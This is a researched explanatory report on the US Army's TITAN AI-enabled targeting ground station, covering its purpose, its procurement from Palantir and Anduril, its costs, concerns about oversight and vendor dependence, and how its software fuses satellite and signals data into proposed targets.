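# TITAN: the US Army's AI-enabled targeting ground station

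## Why the Army wanted a new targeting ground station

The Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, or TITAN, is a US Army ground station mounted on a truck or a lighter military vehicle. It gathers data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors, uses artificial intelligence (AI) to identify likely enemy targets, and sends proposed targets to the units that fire the Army's long-range weapons. As of December 2026, the program is moving from prototypes to production. The data-analysis company Palantir, which won the prototype contract in 2024, has delivered ten systems. In September 2026 the Army ordered eight more from Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril, for delivery over 18 months, according to Lawrence's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026). More orders should follow in fiscal 2027, the budget year that began in October 2026, according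 to Axios' *Army taps Palantir for 8 AI-fueled TITAN trucks* (2026).

### From a satellite image to a strike

Before an artillery battery can use a satellite's picture of a missile launcher, someone has to bring the data down, turn them into an image or a set of coordinates, work out what they show and send the result to the battery. Soldiers do this work at a ground station. The U.S. Army's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2014), a fact sheet on an older family of such equipment, lists parts including controls and downlinks for the sensors (downlinks are radio links that bring data down from a satellite or aircraft), computers to process the data, and tools that help analysts interpret and distribute the results.

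The ground station occupies the middle of what soldiers call a targeting chain, the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. For an enemy rocket launcher far behind the front line, the chain runs roughly like this:

1. A satellite, aircraft or ground sensor detects something that may be a launcher.
2. The data travel to a ground station.
3. Software and analysts work out what the object is and where it is. If several sensors have picked it up, they combine the reports into one account of the same object, which is data fusion.
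4. An analyst proposes the launcher for attack. This is a target nomination, and at this point nobody has decided to strike.
5. A commander decides whether to attack.
6. A firing unit matches a weapon to the target and fires.
7. Sensors look again, and analysts judge whether the strike destroyed the launcher.

TITAN receives the data, helps to recognize and locate the object, and sends the target nomination to the firing units' network. In a request for information to companies, reproduced by the contract-tracking site HigherGov, the Army described the output as "target nominations directly to fires command and control networks". The decision to strike and the choice of weapon are made outside the station. In August 2020 Willie Nelson, who led the Army's team for navigation and space technology, described a separate program, SHOT, that compares targets with the weapons available and passes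 the match to the artillery's own fire-control software. His account, in C4ISRNet's *How the Army plans to use space and artificial intelligence*, is the fullest early description of the targeting process TITAN was to join. He stressed that the process had humans in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action. A ground station could also receive images taken after a strike, but the Army's public case for TITAN has focused on the steps before a strike.

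### Weapons that outranged the Army's sight

After the Vietnam War, the Army organized itself to stop Soviet armor in Europe, and its intelligence analysts trained to detect tank columns more than 150 nautical miles (about 280 kilometers) away in any weather. During two decades of fighting insurgents, the analysts learned to find whoever was using a particular push-to-talk radio or cell phone in an area of interest. Aviation Week's *The Weekly Debrief* column from October 2020 describes this history and the Army's later shift to preparing for a possible war with China or Russia, which again required it to detect distant targets.

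Long-range precision fires, the Army's term for missiles, rockets and artillery meant to hit distant targets accurately, were among its most prominent purchases. TITAN was a small item beside them, with $30 million in the fiscal 2021 budget. But a missile that can fly hundreds of kilometers needs the coordinates of a distant target, and the Army's existing units could not reliably supply them. Brig. Gen. Rob Collins, who ran the office that buys the Army's intelligence and electronic-warfare equipment, said in October 2019 that "in order to target deep, we have to be able to see deep", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Army’s TITAN Ground Station To Link Multi-Domain Sensors to Shooters* (2019).

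Deep sensing is the Army's name for finding and locating enemy forces far beyond the front line. By August 2021 the Army was describing it as its "number one gap" in large-scale combat, meaning war between whole armies. The phrase appears in *TITAN Brings Together Systems For Next Generation Intelligence Capabilities* (Higgins, 2021), an article from the organization that was buying TITAN. Another Army article, *TITAN pre-prototype illuminates the way forward* (Lee, 2024), contains almost the same sentence. The ranking is the Army's own, and both articles make the case for the program.

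Forward observers, the soldiers who watch for targets and direct artillery, can see only as far as the terrain allows. Aircraft see farther, but they have to survive the enemy's air defenses. A satellite can collect data deep inside defended territory when an aircraft may be unable to get close. Nelson went further, telling C4ISRNet that the deeper the Army looked, the less it could assume control of the air, and that "the only avenue we have is to sense from space". Nelson's job was to promote space technology, and "only" was too strong, since the Army went on planning new sensor aircraft for TITAN to draw on.

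The problem with satellites was delay. A satellite usually had to wait until it passed over a suitable ground station before it could send its data down, and if that station was in the United States, the data then had to travel back to the theater of war. Nelson said this could take hours or even days. Launcher crews, meanwhile, set up, fire and drive off, a tactic soldiers call "shoot and scoot". A launcher that leaves at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within about 7 kilometers of its firing position after ten minutes and within 240 kilometers after six hours, when the original coordinates would be worthless. The Army therefore cared about the sensor-to-shooter time, from a sensor's detection of a target to a weapon's engagement of it, and a station close to the fighting would remove the longest wait.

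Army commanders also could not simply point a large reconnaissance satellite at a particular valley, because these satellites were few and belonged to the intelligence agencies and the Air Force. Collins wanted the new station to send requests up as well as bring data down, so that commanders in the field could direct satellites to the places they cared about.

### Multi-domain operations

The doctrine behind this was multi-domain operations, which Breaking Defense (2020) defined as connecting sensors and weapons across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace so that they can share targeting data in seconds. For instance, a satellite might find a target for a ground launcher with no aircraft or ground patrol involved. TITAN was to take data from space, air and land sensors, leaving the sea and cyberspace to others. The Pentagon had a parallel plan, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to link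 the sensors and weapons of all the services. In October 2020, the TITAN team was still working out how its station would fit with the Air Force's contribution to that plan.

The Army created Multi-Domain Task Forces to put the doctrine into practice. *The long reach of the US Army's Multi-Domain Task Forces, explained* (Arthur, 2026) describes their purpose as serving as eyes and ears in faraway places and aiming long-range weapons at locations that would matter in a conflict. One formation therefore handles both parts of the Army's problem, finding targets and shooting at them. In 2019 the Army was building up task forces in the Pacific and in Europe, each with a unit for intelligence, information, cyber, electronic warfare and space. TITAN was to work with that unit, and Collins called it a "key enabler" for the task force (Kimmons, 2019, *TITAN system being developed to tie 'deep sensing'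 to long-range fires*). In December 2024, the 1st Multi-Domain Task Force became the first unit to receive the larger version of the prototype (Glidewell, 2024, *1st Multi-Domain Task Force (MDTF) Adopts TITAN*).

### The stations TITAN was to replace

In 2019 the Army already had about 101 tactical ground stations, about 13 operational ones and a "smattering" of other vehicles for distributing intelligence, according to Collins. Some could not exchange data with the others, and some were hard to move. Kimmons, covering the same conference, reports that Collins also said some suited only one level of command and were less adaptable and less easy to use than the Army wanted.

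In a request for information carried by the bidding site BidNet Direct, the Army named four systems whose work TITAN was to take over. The best known was the Tactical Intelligence Ground Station, a Humvee-mounted system that let analysts search large stores of classified and unclassified records. It and the Operational-Intelligence Ground Station belonged to the Distributed Common Ground System-Army family. The other two were satellite terminals, the Remote Ground Terminal and the Advanced Miniaturized Data Acquisition System Dissemination Vehicle (ADV). Both terminals came from the Army's Tactical Exploitation of National Capabilities (TENCAP) office, which builds and tests prototypes of such equipment.

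Separate stations slow targeting because information about one target arrives in different places. Suppose a satellite image shows a vehicle at the edge of a wood, and an hour later a receiver picks up a military radio in the same area. If the image and the radio signal go to different stations, an analyst has to move data between them, allow for the error in each position and the gap in time, and judge whether both reports concern the same vehicle. In *US Army preps for TITAN ground station experimentation*, Nelson told Munoz that each stop for analysis takes time and leaves more room for error. This is surely true of copying data and handing it over, but less obviously true of the analysis itself, since a pause may also give an analyst time to notice that a supposed launcher is a fuel truck.

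The Army had merged systems into one vehicle before, but this had not guaranteed a station that soldiers could rely on. According to General Dynamics Mission Systems' product page, *DCGS-A Tactical Ground Station*, the company's Humvee-mounted station replaced nine "stove-piped" systems, meaning systems that don't share data. In 2015, Pentagon testers found that users of the wider DCGS-A family's software who had heavy workloads, including analysts who supported artillery, had to restart it about every 20 hours.

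### The trial in Germany and the pre-prototypes

The Army tested the idea with a surrogate ground station before it had a TITAN. In March 2020, at a live-fire exercise in Germany, government and commercial satellites collected ordinary images, radar images and the locations of radio emitters. The surrogate received the data there, the team worked out target coordinates and fed them to the artillery's fire-control software, and units fired. Data managers at each point along the route recorded how quickly the data moved on, which gave the Army real timings for its war games.

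Nelson said afterward that the Army was cutting delays "from hours down to minutes" but would not give a figure. The trial established that the whole chain could run inside the theater, without going through the United States. The public has only Nelson's general description of how fast the chain ran and how often the coordinates were right. Later that year, the Army evaluated another surrogate at Project Convergence, its exercise for new technology, together with Prometheus, a machine-learning program for recognizing threats in satellite data, according to the U.S. Army's *AI software prototype expedites Army sensor, shooter capabilities*.

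In September 2020 the defense contractor Northrop Grumman announced an order for two early ground stations, which the Army came to call pre-prototypes. According to Strout's *US Army to get two new ground station prototypes in 2022* (2020), the customers were TENCAP and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. The stations handled only space data. They were to combine existing hardware and software, draw on commercial and military satellites, and show what satellites could add where enemy defenses keep other forces at a distance. The company's announcement, carried in ASDNews as *NGC Developing Ground Station Prototypes for US Army's TITAN Program* (2020), said the full mobile station, with links to airborne and ground sensors, would come from a separate purchase.

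Aviation Week described the order as risk reduction. If the satellite link did not work, the Army would find out on two small machines before it tried to combine every kind of sensor in one vehicle. The Army planned to use both in exercises and then leave them with the Multi-Domain Task Forces. An Army spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2020 that a production decision on the full TITAN would come by the end of fiscal 2023, with the first systems reaching units in fiscal 2024. The production order came about three years after the fiscal 2023 deadline.

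Northrop Grumman showed a pre-prototype at Project Convergence in 2022, and by March 2024 a task force was using one. Chief Warrant Officer 3 Christopher Trader, the officer in charge of it, told Lee that it increased commanders' trust in the intelligence they received, because firing units could take the data and choose a weapon. Trader said the station would "absolutely not" make forward observers obsolete, because it looked at distances beyond what they could see. Richard Thompson, who led TENCAP's ground-station work, said the space functions would later go into the single, full TITAN.

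Trader's testimony is somewhat credible because it comes from a user whose job was to test the equipment and find improvements. But the Army published it in an article that mentions no faults and gives no figures for accuracy or speed. The testimony supports the claim that soldiers found satellite data useful for deep targeting, but it is little evidence of how well the machine performed.

### What the Army asked for in 2021

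The Army wanted the full TITAN to be one design for many levels of command. In a December 2019 notice quoted by Inside Defense, it asked for a mobile station that could serve everything from a brigade, which has a few thousand soldiers, up to a field army, using vehicles and shelters those units already had. That range made a single vehicle impractical, so by 2020 the Army planned a large version on a five-ton truck and a smaller one on a Humvee or its successor, the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle.

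Under the plan Higgins described in August 2021, the station would take in data from space, high-altitude, aerial and ground sensors at the same time. It would receive some satellite data by direct downlink and the rest over networks. The plan depended on a new antenna that could handle several links and frequency bands at once. The Army listed this antenna, along with AI, as a critical technology still to be developed. Some of the sensors were also still only planned, including a new set of reconnaissance aircraft and a ground vehicle for intercepting signals, so TITAN's value would depend partly on whether those programs succeeded.

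The Army also wanted a modular, open architecture, in which parts connect through common standards, so it could add or replace one without rebuilding the rest. Collins compared this to Lego, with a base station that takes extra equipment for a particular region or mission. Software was to follow the same principle, with frequent updates instead of a fixed product. This modularity was at least as important as the AI, because the Army had just counted more than a hundred stations, some of which could not communicate with each other.

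The Army wanted AI in TITAN because of the volume of data; Collins had warned in 2019 that the new sensors would produce more than intelligence soldiers could process. The Army therefore asked for software that would use several sensors at once to recognize and identify targets automatically and calculate their positions. Col. Christopher Anderson, the project manager and a former artillery officer, said TITAN would "generate target nominations at the speed of future conflict". Samantha Barczak, the product lead, described a more modest role, in which the software would do the "heavy lifting" and leave analysts time to make their own assessments for commanders. One system could fit both descriptions, but the time that automation saves can go either to analysts' judgment or to a faster strike. The published account of the requirement set no figure for either, and no acceptable rate of mistaken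 identifications.

The document was also not yet final. The Army's requirements council was due to review it in the last three months of 2021, by which time Palantir and its rival Raytheon would have spent most of a year designing the station.

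## The prototype contract and the move to production, 2021 to 2026

Palantir and Raytheon could design TITAN before the Army had finished writing its requirement because the Army paid them through other transaction agreements, which are government contracts outside the standard procurement rules that agencies often use for prototypes. Congress created these agreements in 1989 as a pilot program to bring in organizations that did not usually do military work, such as universities, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a critical report from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Pentagon spending on them grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024.

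The Army also managed TITAN under middle tier acquisition, a fast-track system Congress created in 2016 for programs that can deliver within two to five years. In a traditional program, a company builds to requirements the Army fixed in advance. On the "rapid prototyping" path, the Army starts with a looser list of desired characteristics, has soldiers try early versions, and changes the design as it learns. It has five years to show that the prototype works. In *Army Acquisition Moves Fast with MTA Pathways* (Nesaw, 2025), TITAN's chief engineer, Greg Faragher, said that the program had "no formal requirements" and that this route got it into a competition faster.

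### Palantir against Raytheon

Palantir had already fought the Army in court over intelligence software. In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2016), the Court of Federal Claims blocked the Army's plan to hire a contractor to develop a new version of DCGS-A, the older intelligence system, because the Army had not properly determined whether commercial products such as Palantir's could do the job. The Federal Circuit upheld the injunction on appeal (*Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, 2018).

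The Army began the TITAN competition in January 2021 by awarding Palantir and Raytheon $8.5 million each for about a year of design work, according to Defense Daily's *Army Selects Palantir, Raytheon To Support Development Of TITAN Intelligence System*. Palantir said its agreement could be worth about $250 million over four phases. During the design year, more than 140 intelligence analysts and maintainers took part in trials to improve the screens and working procedures, according to the U.S. Army. Both companies then went through a design review and a technical demonstration in late 2021.

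In June 2022, the Army gave each company a fixed-price agreement worth another $36 million to build one working prototype of TITAN Advanced, the larger variant. Soldiers also tried these prototypes. Anduril (2024), which was on Palantir's team, described trials to check whether the station could fuse data near the front, using crewed aircraft, overhead sensors and ground sensors from several of the armed services. The Army then compared the two prototypes in a final demonstration. The agreements were for 14 months, but the Army did not announce a winner until March 2024.

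Palantir won a $178.4 million contract to deliver five Advanced and five Basic prototypes and to integrate new technologies. Col. Anderson told Defense Daily that these included AI models, antennas and tougher computers. The announcement, Nesaw's *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype* (2024), mentions the requirements, the soldiers' feedback and the final demonstration but gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether Palantir won on performance, price or both.

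### Who built what

Axios' *Palantir's AI-fueled TITAN trucks are rolling into U.S. Army hands* (2025) reported that the choice of Palantir surprised people in the industry, some of whom doubted that a software company could produce hardened military vehicles. Akash Jain, who runs Palantir's US government business, told Axios that "Palantir does not bend metal". Palantir led the team and supplied the software, and other companies did the rest of the work.

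Anduril had the largest hardware job. It had been the lead hardware architect since 2021, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Anduril to Deliver Hardware and Shelter Integration for Army’s TITAN Program*, and it builds the equipment at its plant in Costa Mesa, California. Pacific Defense handled the open electronics standards, which were also meant to make the equipment smaller. Northrop Grumman, which had built the pre-prototypes, contributed manufacturing experience. One of its vice presidents told Axios that the company could compare the welds on TITAN with those on its space tanks.

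The other partners were L3Harris Technologies, Sierra Nevada Corporation, Strategic Technology Consulting and World Wide Technology. Public descriptions of their work give little detail. GovCon Wire's *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders* says only that they provide "capabilities and technologies". All four were still on the team in September 2026, but Palantir's list of partners no longer included Northrop Grumman or Pacific Defense. Neither Palantir nor the Army explained the change when they announced the production orders.

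### Ten prototypes delivered, nine retained

The first prototype reached Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington, in July 2024, according to *Army’s first TITAN ground station prototype delivered at JBLM* (Glidewell, 2024). Engineers then spent several months integrating and testing it and training its users before handing it to the 1st Multi-Domain Task Force on December 18, as Glidewell later reported. This explains why *TITAN prototyping phase will include more variants for more vehicles* (Minadeo, 2024) gives December 18 as its arrival date. Defense Daily's *Palantir Delivers Two More TITAN Intel Ground Station Prototypes To Army* gives August 2024, which is probably a small error because the Army announced the delivery on July 30.

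In March 2025 Palantir delivered one Advanced and one Basic system. Albon (2025), in *Palantir delivers first 2 next-gen targeting systems to Army*, called them the first two, while Axios counted three in total. The counts are consistent because Palantir described the pair as the first systems "of this phase", meaning the phase that began with the 2024 award. The other system, delivered in July 2024, was therefore probably the one Palantir had built for the competition. The Army had said in 2022 that it would issue the winning prototype to a unit.

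This makes the total number of prototypes less certain. One competition prototype plus ten new ones would make eleven, which was the Army's plan in August 2022, according to Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing Two Variants Of TITAN Intelligence Ground Station*. But Glidewell, reporting on the July delivery, called that machine "one of ten", and in 2026 Maj. Dell Barnes, an Army product manager, told Lawrence that ten had arrived: five on medium trucks, three on Joint Light Tactical Vehicles and two on a lighter vehicle, the Infantry Squad Vehicle – Utility.

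The Army's announcement of the production orders, as quoted by OODA Loop, mentions nine prototypes that it "currently retains for operational use". Ten and nine can both be right if the Army received ten prototypes and nine are still available to units. The tenth might be a test machine, or the Army might have retired the competition prototype, but it has not explained the difference. If the Army keeps all nine prototypes, the eight production systems would bring the operational fleet to 17.

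The mix of vehicles also changed. The Army had planned five identical Advanced systems and five identical Basic ones, but in December 2024 Anderson told Minadeo that a "one-size-fits-all" version had been "the wrong approach". The next year, the Army and its contractors fitted TITAN to an Infantry Squad Vehicle in three months, according to *ATI-inspired sprint yields new TITAN ISV prototype* (Minadeo, 2025). Army officials told Lawrence that soldiers had asked for a system commanders could put on many kinds of vehicle, and that the Army would explore more options in another round of rapid prototyping. The drawback is that each new vehicle needs its own arrangements for power, cooling and mounting.

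Richard Licata, who manages the Army's intelligence systems, called the program's pace "rocket fast" because he counted 24 months from its start to the arrival of the first system. His team told Nesaw that a traditional program would have needed two years just to reach its critical design review. But 24 months before July 2024 is mid-2022, and Palantir and Raytheon had already passed their design review by then. The first delivery came about three and a half years after the first design awards. The design review came within about a year of those awards, so the fast track probably saved some time, though less than Licata's figure implies.

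### The production orders

On September 1, 2026, the Army announced production orders for four Advanced and four Basic systems, with the last due by about March 2028. Palantir received $127 million and Anduril $65 million. The Army had hoped to reach this point in fiscal 2026 and did so a month before the fiscal year ended, but it missed a more recent target of making a decision in the first half of 2026, which Minadeo reported in October 2025.

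Anduril now has its own Army order to make the vehicle-mounted equipment and shelters and install the power, cooling and control systems. Giangreco (2026), in *US Army awards $192M to Palantir, Anduril for TITAN production*, reports that Palantir still leads production. Palantir's agreement also covers integrating new technologies and getting the systems to units, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir to Deliver TITANs to Army*. Palantir will also keep maintaining the prototypes.

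The next order, expected in fiscal 2027, would have to be much larger if the Army still wants the 100 to 150 systems that officials had mentioned by March 2025. At eight systems every 18 months, reaching 100 would take almost 19 years.

### What one TITAN costs

The simplest way to estimate the price is to divide each total by the number of systems.

| Purchase | Total | Systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
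| Prototype agreement, 2024 | $178.4 million | 10 | $17.8 million |
| Production orders, 2026 | $192 million | 8 | $24 million |
| Army notice, probably 2025 | up to $1.5 billion | nearly 100 | about $15 million |

The third row comes from Defense Daily's *Army's TITAN Production Deal May Be Worth $1.5 Billion*, which describes an August 15 notice. The notice must be from 2024 or 2025, after the March 2024 award and before the production orders, because Palantir was already building prototypes and production in fiscal 2026 was still a goal. It is more likely from 2025, since Albon wrote in March 2025 that the Army had not said how many systems it would buy.

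The average price of the production systems was about a third higher than that of the prototypes, although production should normally make systems cheaper. Most of the difference arises because the prototype average excludes the $44.5 million that Palantir had already received for its design and its competition prototype. Including that money raises the prototype average to $22.3 million.

The $24 million per system covers more than a truck and its equipment. Anduril's share is about $8.1 million. The other $15.9 million goes to Palantir for software, its partners' contributions, new technology and fielding, and some of these costs may not recur with each additional system. Both purchases were also split evenly between the Advanced version, a large truck with a satellite downlink, and the Basic version, a lighter vehicle without one, so the averages don't show any price difference between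 the two.

The $15 million figure is the least reliable of the three as a price because it is a maximum of $1.5 billion divided by roughly 100 systems. The Army might never spend that much or buy that many. The figure is still some evidence that the Army was planning for a lower average cost in a large purchase, as would be expected when a manufacturer can spread its fixed costs over more machines.

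The contracts also leave out much of the Army's development spending. The two TITAN lines in the Department of War's budget book, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), total $153.4 million for fiscal 2025 and $47.4 million for fiscal 2026, with a request for $39.9 million in fiscal 2027. For earlier years, two compilations of Army budget data by the contract-tracking site HigherGov, *Tactical Intel Targeting Access Node (TITAN) EMD* and *Tactical Intel Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Adv Dev*, give a combined $83.3 million for fiscal 2022, $104.9 million for 2023 and $142.8 million for 2024. Most of the 2024 figure is the amount Congress approved, which may differ slightly from what the Army spent.

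That makes about $484 million over four years. The 2022 and 2024 agreements with Palantir and Raytheon account for at most $250 million of it. The budget lines also pay for work on antennas, cybersecurity assessments and environmental tests. Dividing the $484 million by ten prototypes gives $48 million each, which is as misleading as the $17.8 million figure, because much of the development work will also serve the production systems.

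### Dependence on Palantir and Anduril

Nobody outside the government and the companies can easily judge whether the Army is paying a fair price. On a large contract without enough price competition, the contractor must normally certify its cost data, and the government can recover money if the data are wrong. Toh and Ayoub note that other transaction agreements are exempt from this rule and from the laws that promote competition in government contracting. Under these agreements, contractors can also keep more of the rights to technology the government paid them to develop, which may make later repairs and changes slower and more expensive.

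The complaint about competition only partly fits TITAN. Two companies worked on rival designs for about three years, and the Army compared working prototypes before choosing one, which is more serious competition than many software purchases get. Since March 2024, however, a single team has been developing the system, and a rival would need to match several years of work with soldiers and their data to take over.

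Toh and Ayoub worry more broadly that the Pentagon may be replacing its dependence on a few traditional arms makers with dependence on a few technology companies. Palantir and Anduril are still comparatively small. Each earned roughly $900 million from defense contracts in fiscal 2025, against $35 billion for RTX, Raytheon's parent company. But both are growing quickly and have large agreements with the Army. In 2025 the Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Toh and Ayoub say that it covers TITAN, although the Army bought the prototypes through the separate 2024 agreement. Anduril's March 2026 agreement is worth up to $20 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Army Awards Anduril Contract Worth as Much as $20 billion* (2026), and the Army used that agreement to place the TITAN hardware order.

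The same two companies also supply much of the network around TITAN. Next Generation Command and Control is the Army's program to put commanders' data and software on one network. Anduril leads work on its shared data layer, with Palantir as a partner, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). If the Army became unhappy with either company, it would have to consider the ground station and the network together.

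The other half of the Brennan Center's case concerns oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons and ended its contractor support. Toh and Ayoub argue that this will make it harder to check whether AI-enabled systems work. The cuts are a reason for concern about Pentagon testing in general, but they are not evidence of a fault in TITAN. Toh and Ayoub also describe close personal ties between the companies and the Army. Michael Obadal, a former Anduril director, became undersecretary of the Army in 2025 and is responsible for its acquisition strategy. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, joined an Army Reserve unit that advises on AI. Obadal has promised to stay out of most matters affecting Anduril's finances, and the Army says the reservists will have no part in its contracts with private companies.

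The Army is addressing the problem of dependence through competition and open architecture. It also hired a Lockheed Martin team to build a data layer for one division on the command network, and the U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control* describes the award as part of a competitive effort. In October 2026, C4ISRNet reported contracts with nine companies, worth $93.6 million in total, for applications on the network. These awards bring in more suppliers, but the Army still gave Anduril the lead on the common data layer, with Palantir alongside it.

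Open architecture should help most with hardware such as antennas and processors, which the Army could buy from another company. Palantir's software would be much harder to replace, because analysts have learned to work with it and it combines data from all the sensors. The Army would also need the right to use the interfaces between that software and the rest of the system, and the award announcements do not list which rights it holds.

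## How TITAN turns sensor data into proposed targets

The Army has publicly described TITAN's inputs and outputs, but has said much less about the software that turns one into the other. General knowledge of similar systems fills many of the gaps, but it can't show which methods Palantir chose.

### One launcher, from satellite to commander

Suppose an enemy crew hides a rocket launcher in an orchard 150 kilometers behind the front. A satellite photographs the orchard, and 20 minutes later an aircraft's receiver picks up a military radio nearby. TITAN takes in both kinds of data, which Lawrence calls geospatial intelligence (mostly imagery) and signals intelligence. According to L3Harris' *Target Earlier, Fire Faster* (2025), the data can arrive over Link 16 (a radio network for sharing tactical data), the Global Broadcast Service (which sends large files one way by satellite) or commercial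 satellite internet.

The software must then find the launcher in the picture. AI automatically recognizes targets and calculates their coordinates, according to Shephard Media's *Palantir bags $178 million US Army TITAN deep sensing contract*. The Army's public descriptions give no further detail. In most such systems, developers train a model on thousands of images in which people have marked the vehicles. The model then draws boxes around likely vehicles in a new image and gives each one a label and a score, such as "launcher, 0.87". Operators choose the score that triggers an alert, and a lower cutoff finds more launchers but produces more false alerts. For radio signals, software usually compares a transmission's frequency and pattern with a library of known equipment.

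How precisely the software can locate the launcher depends on the sensor. To turn a spot in an image into coordinates, the software needs the satellite's position, the camera's direction and the height of the ground. For a satellite 500 kilometers directly overhead, an error of a thousandth of a degree in the camera's direction moves the result by about 9 meters. Radio bearings are usually much less precise. If a receiver 100 kilometers away gets the direction wrong by one degree, the estimate misses the transmitter by about 1.7 kilometers. So the image would supply the aiming point, and the radio signal would add evidence that the object in the orchard is a military vehicle.

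Data fusion joins the two reports. The software typically checks whether the vehicle in the image is within the area the radio could have been in, whether the times are close enough, and whether launcher crews use that type of radio. If so, it merges the reports and assigns the result a higher confidence. It can mistakenly merge reports of two different vehicles or list one vehicle twice. Army officials have confirmed that TITAN fuses imagery with signals, but they have not confirmed what rules it applies.

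The station next filters and ranks the candidates. Maj. Barnes compared the analyst's job to looking for one needle in a basket of needles, and said the AI removes those that lack the right characteristics. He told Lawrence that the software then presents recommendations of "higher probability", but he did not say how high the probability has to be. A score of 0.9 from a model does not necessarily mean that it is right nine times out of ten, and testers would have to check this by comparing the scores with targets whose identity they already know.

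An analyst in the station or in a separate vehicle beside it approves or rejects each recommendation. Barnes called the analyst the "approving authority" for targets going to the firing units. In the same answer, he said a human would always be "on the loop", a term for systems that can proceed on their own while a person supervises and may intervene. A person who must approve every target is "in the loop", and critics dispute how much control such approval gives.

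If the analyst approves the launcher, the station sends the nomination to the firing unit's network, and a commander decides whether to strike. The Army also wants to use satellite data from TITAN to assess the damage after a strike, according to HigherGov's *National Capabilities Integration (MIP)*, a summary of the fiscal 2026 budget documents.

### What the direct downlink saves

TITAN Advanced can receive data directly from the government's intelligence satellites through a "space kit" from Northrop Grumman. The Basic version gets satellite data through facilities such as those of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. AFCEA's *U.S. Army Poised for Next Phase of AI-Enabled TITAN Intelligence Node* (2023) reports that Brig. Gen. Ed Barker, who then ran the office responsible for TITAN, explained this difference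 to reporters in December 2023. Barker said the direct link removed "additional cycle time", but gave no figure.

On the indirect route, the satellite sends its image of the launcher in the orchard to another ground station, a facility handles it alongside other work, and a network carries the result to the Basic station. The Advanced station's downlink avoids these steps. A satellite 500 kilometers up is above the horizon for any station within about 2,400 kilometers, so in principle it could photograph the orchard and send the image to a nearby Advanced station on the same pass.

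The downlink doesn't shorten the wait for a satellite to pass over the orchard. If satellites pass every three hours, a launcher that arrives just after a pass has almost three hours to fire and leave, whichever version the Army has nearby. The software and the analyst also need the same amount of time to examine the image. The Advanced version would help most when jamming or damage cuts the long-distance network, because a Basic station would then lose its satellite data and have to rely on local sensors.

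The Advanced version has a downlink and more data storage, so it needs a larger truck that is harder to hide and move. The Basic version is for smaller units that have to travel light.

The budget documents summarized by HigherGov may also explain why Northrop Grumman is not on Palantir's list of partners. The Army funds the space kits through a separate budget line, under which Northrop integrates them and tests new equipment for handling images and signals. So Northrop may still be working on TITAN without being on Palantir's team.

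### Why most alerts can be false

Because launchers are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alerts. The following example uses invented numbers, not TITAN performance data.

Suppose a satellite image covers 10,000 objects, of which 20 are launchers. The detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects. It finds 19 launchers and raises about 200 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in ten is correct. At two minutes per alert, one analyst would need more than seven hours to check them all, by which time many of the launchers would have left.

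Now suppose the software passes on an alert only if a radio signal from the same place also suggests a launcher. Real launchers produce such a match 80% of the time, and false alerts do so 5% of the time, perhaps because a truck is parked near a military radio. About 15 launchers and 10 false alerts remain. The analyst can check all 25 in 50 minutes, and 60% of them are real. However, the system now misses about 5 launchers, while the image detector alone missed one.

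The small number of false alerts depends on the two sensors making unrelated mistakes. A farm truck that looks like a launcher from above is no more likely than any other truck to transmit like one. But an enemy could put a radio transmitter inside a wooden launcher. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 objects are decoys that neither sensor can tell from launchers.

| Stage (invented numbers) | Launchers | Decoys | Other objects |
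|---|---|---|---|
| In the image | 20 | 20 | 9,960 |
| Flagged by the image detector | 19 | 19 | about 200 |
| Left after the signals match | about 15 | about 15 | about 10 |

The share of real launchers on the list drops from 60% to 38%. An ordinary object has a 0.1% chance of passing both checks (0.02 × 0.05), while a decoy has a 76% chance (0.95 × 0.80). Raising the detector's cutoff would not help, since the decoys score as well as the launchers. The analyst would need evidence that the decoy does not imitate, such as engine heat or tracks in the mud.

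A simpler countermeasure is to stay off the radio. If silence reduced the match rate for launchers from 80% to 20%, only about 4 of the 20 would reach the analyst. Always requiring a match between two sensors therefore gives the enemy an easy way to hide. A better system would pass a very clear image to the analyst even without a radio signal. The Army has not said which approach TITAN takes.

### Project Linchpin and the supply of AI models

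The Army created Project Linchpin as a common pipeline for AI in sensing, targeting and intelligence, according to AFCEA's *Project Linchpin Aims to Be the Keystone for Army Artificial Intelligence*. It did not want each company to build and maintain its own AI models privately. Linchpin grew partly out of TITAN, according to Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI*. Schere (2023) reported in *Army's Project Linchpin will initially support TITAN* that Linchpin would also support the station in its initial stages.

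*The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (European Security & Defence, 2025) describes a pipeline that begins with collecting and checking sensor data. Developers prepare the data, train models in a secure environment and send them to cloud systems and battlefield networks. They then monitor the models in use and improve them with feedback from soldiers. Common standards keep each model separate from the software around it, so in principle the Army could replace TITAN's launcher detector with another company's while keeping Palantir's screens and fusion software. That would make the Army less dependent on Palantir for the models, which improve faster than the rest of the system.

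Updates matter because an enemy can change what a launcher looks like. Bradley Boyd of Stanford University's Hoover Institution told European Security & Defence that an enemy would probably alter its equipment's signature, so the recognition data would "quickly be obsolete". The Army could train a new model, but Boyd said its networks were not good enough to send updates promptly to equipment in the field. A station near the front could therefore still be running an outdated model after the enemy had changed its equipment. Boyd had no direct experience of Linchpin, but the concern applies to any system that recognizes targets from past examples.

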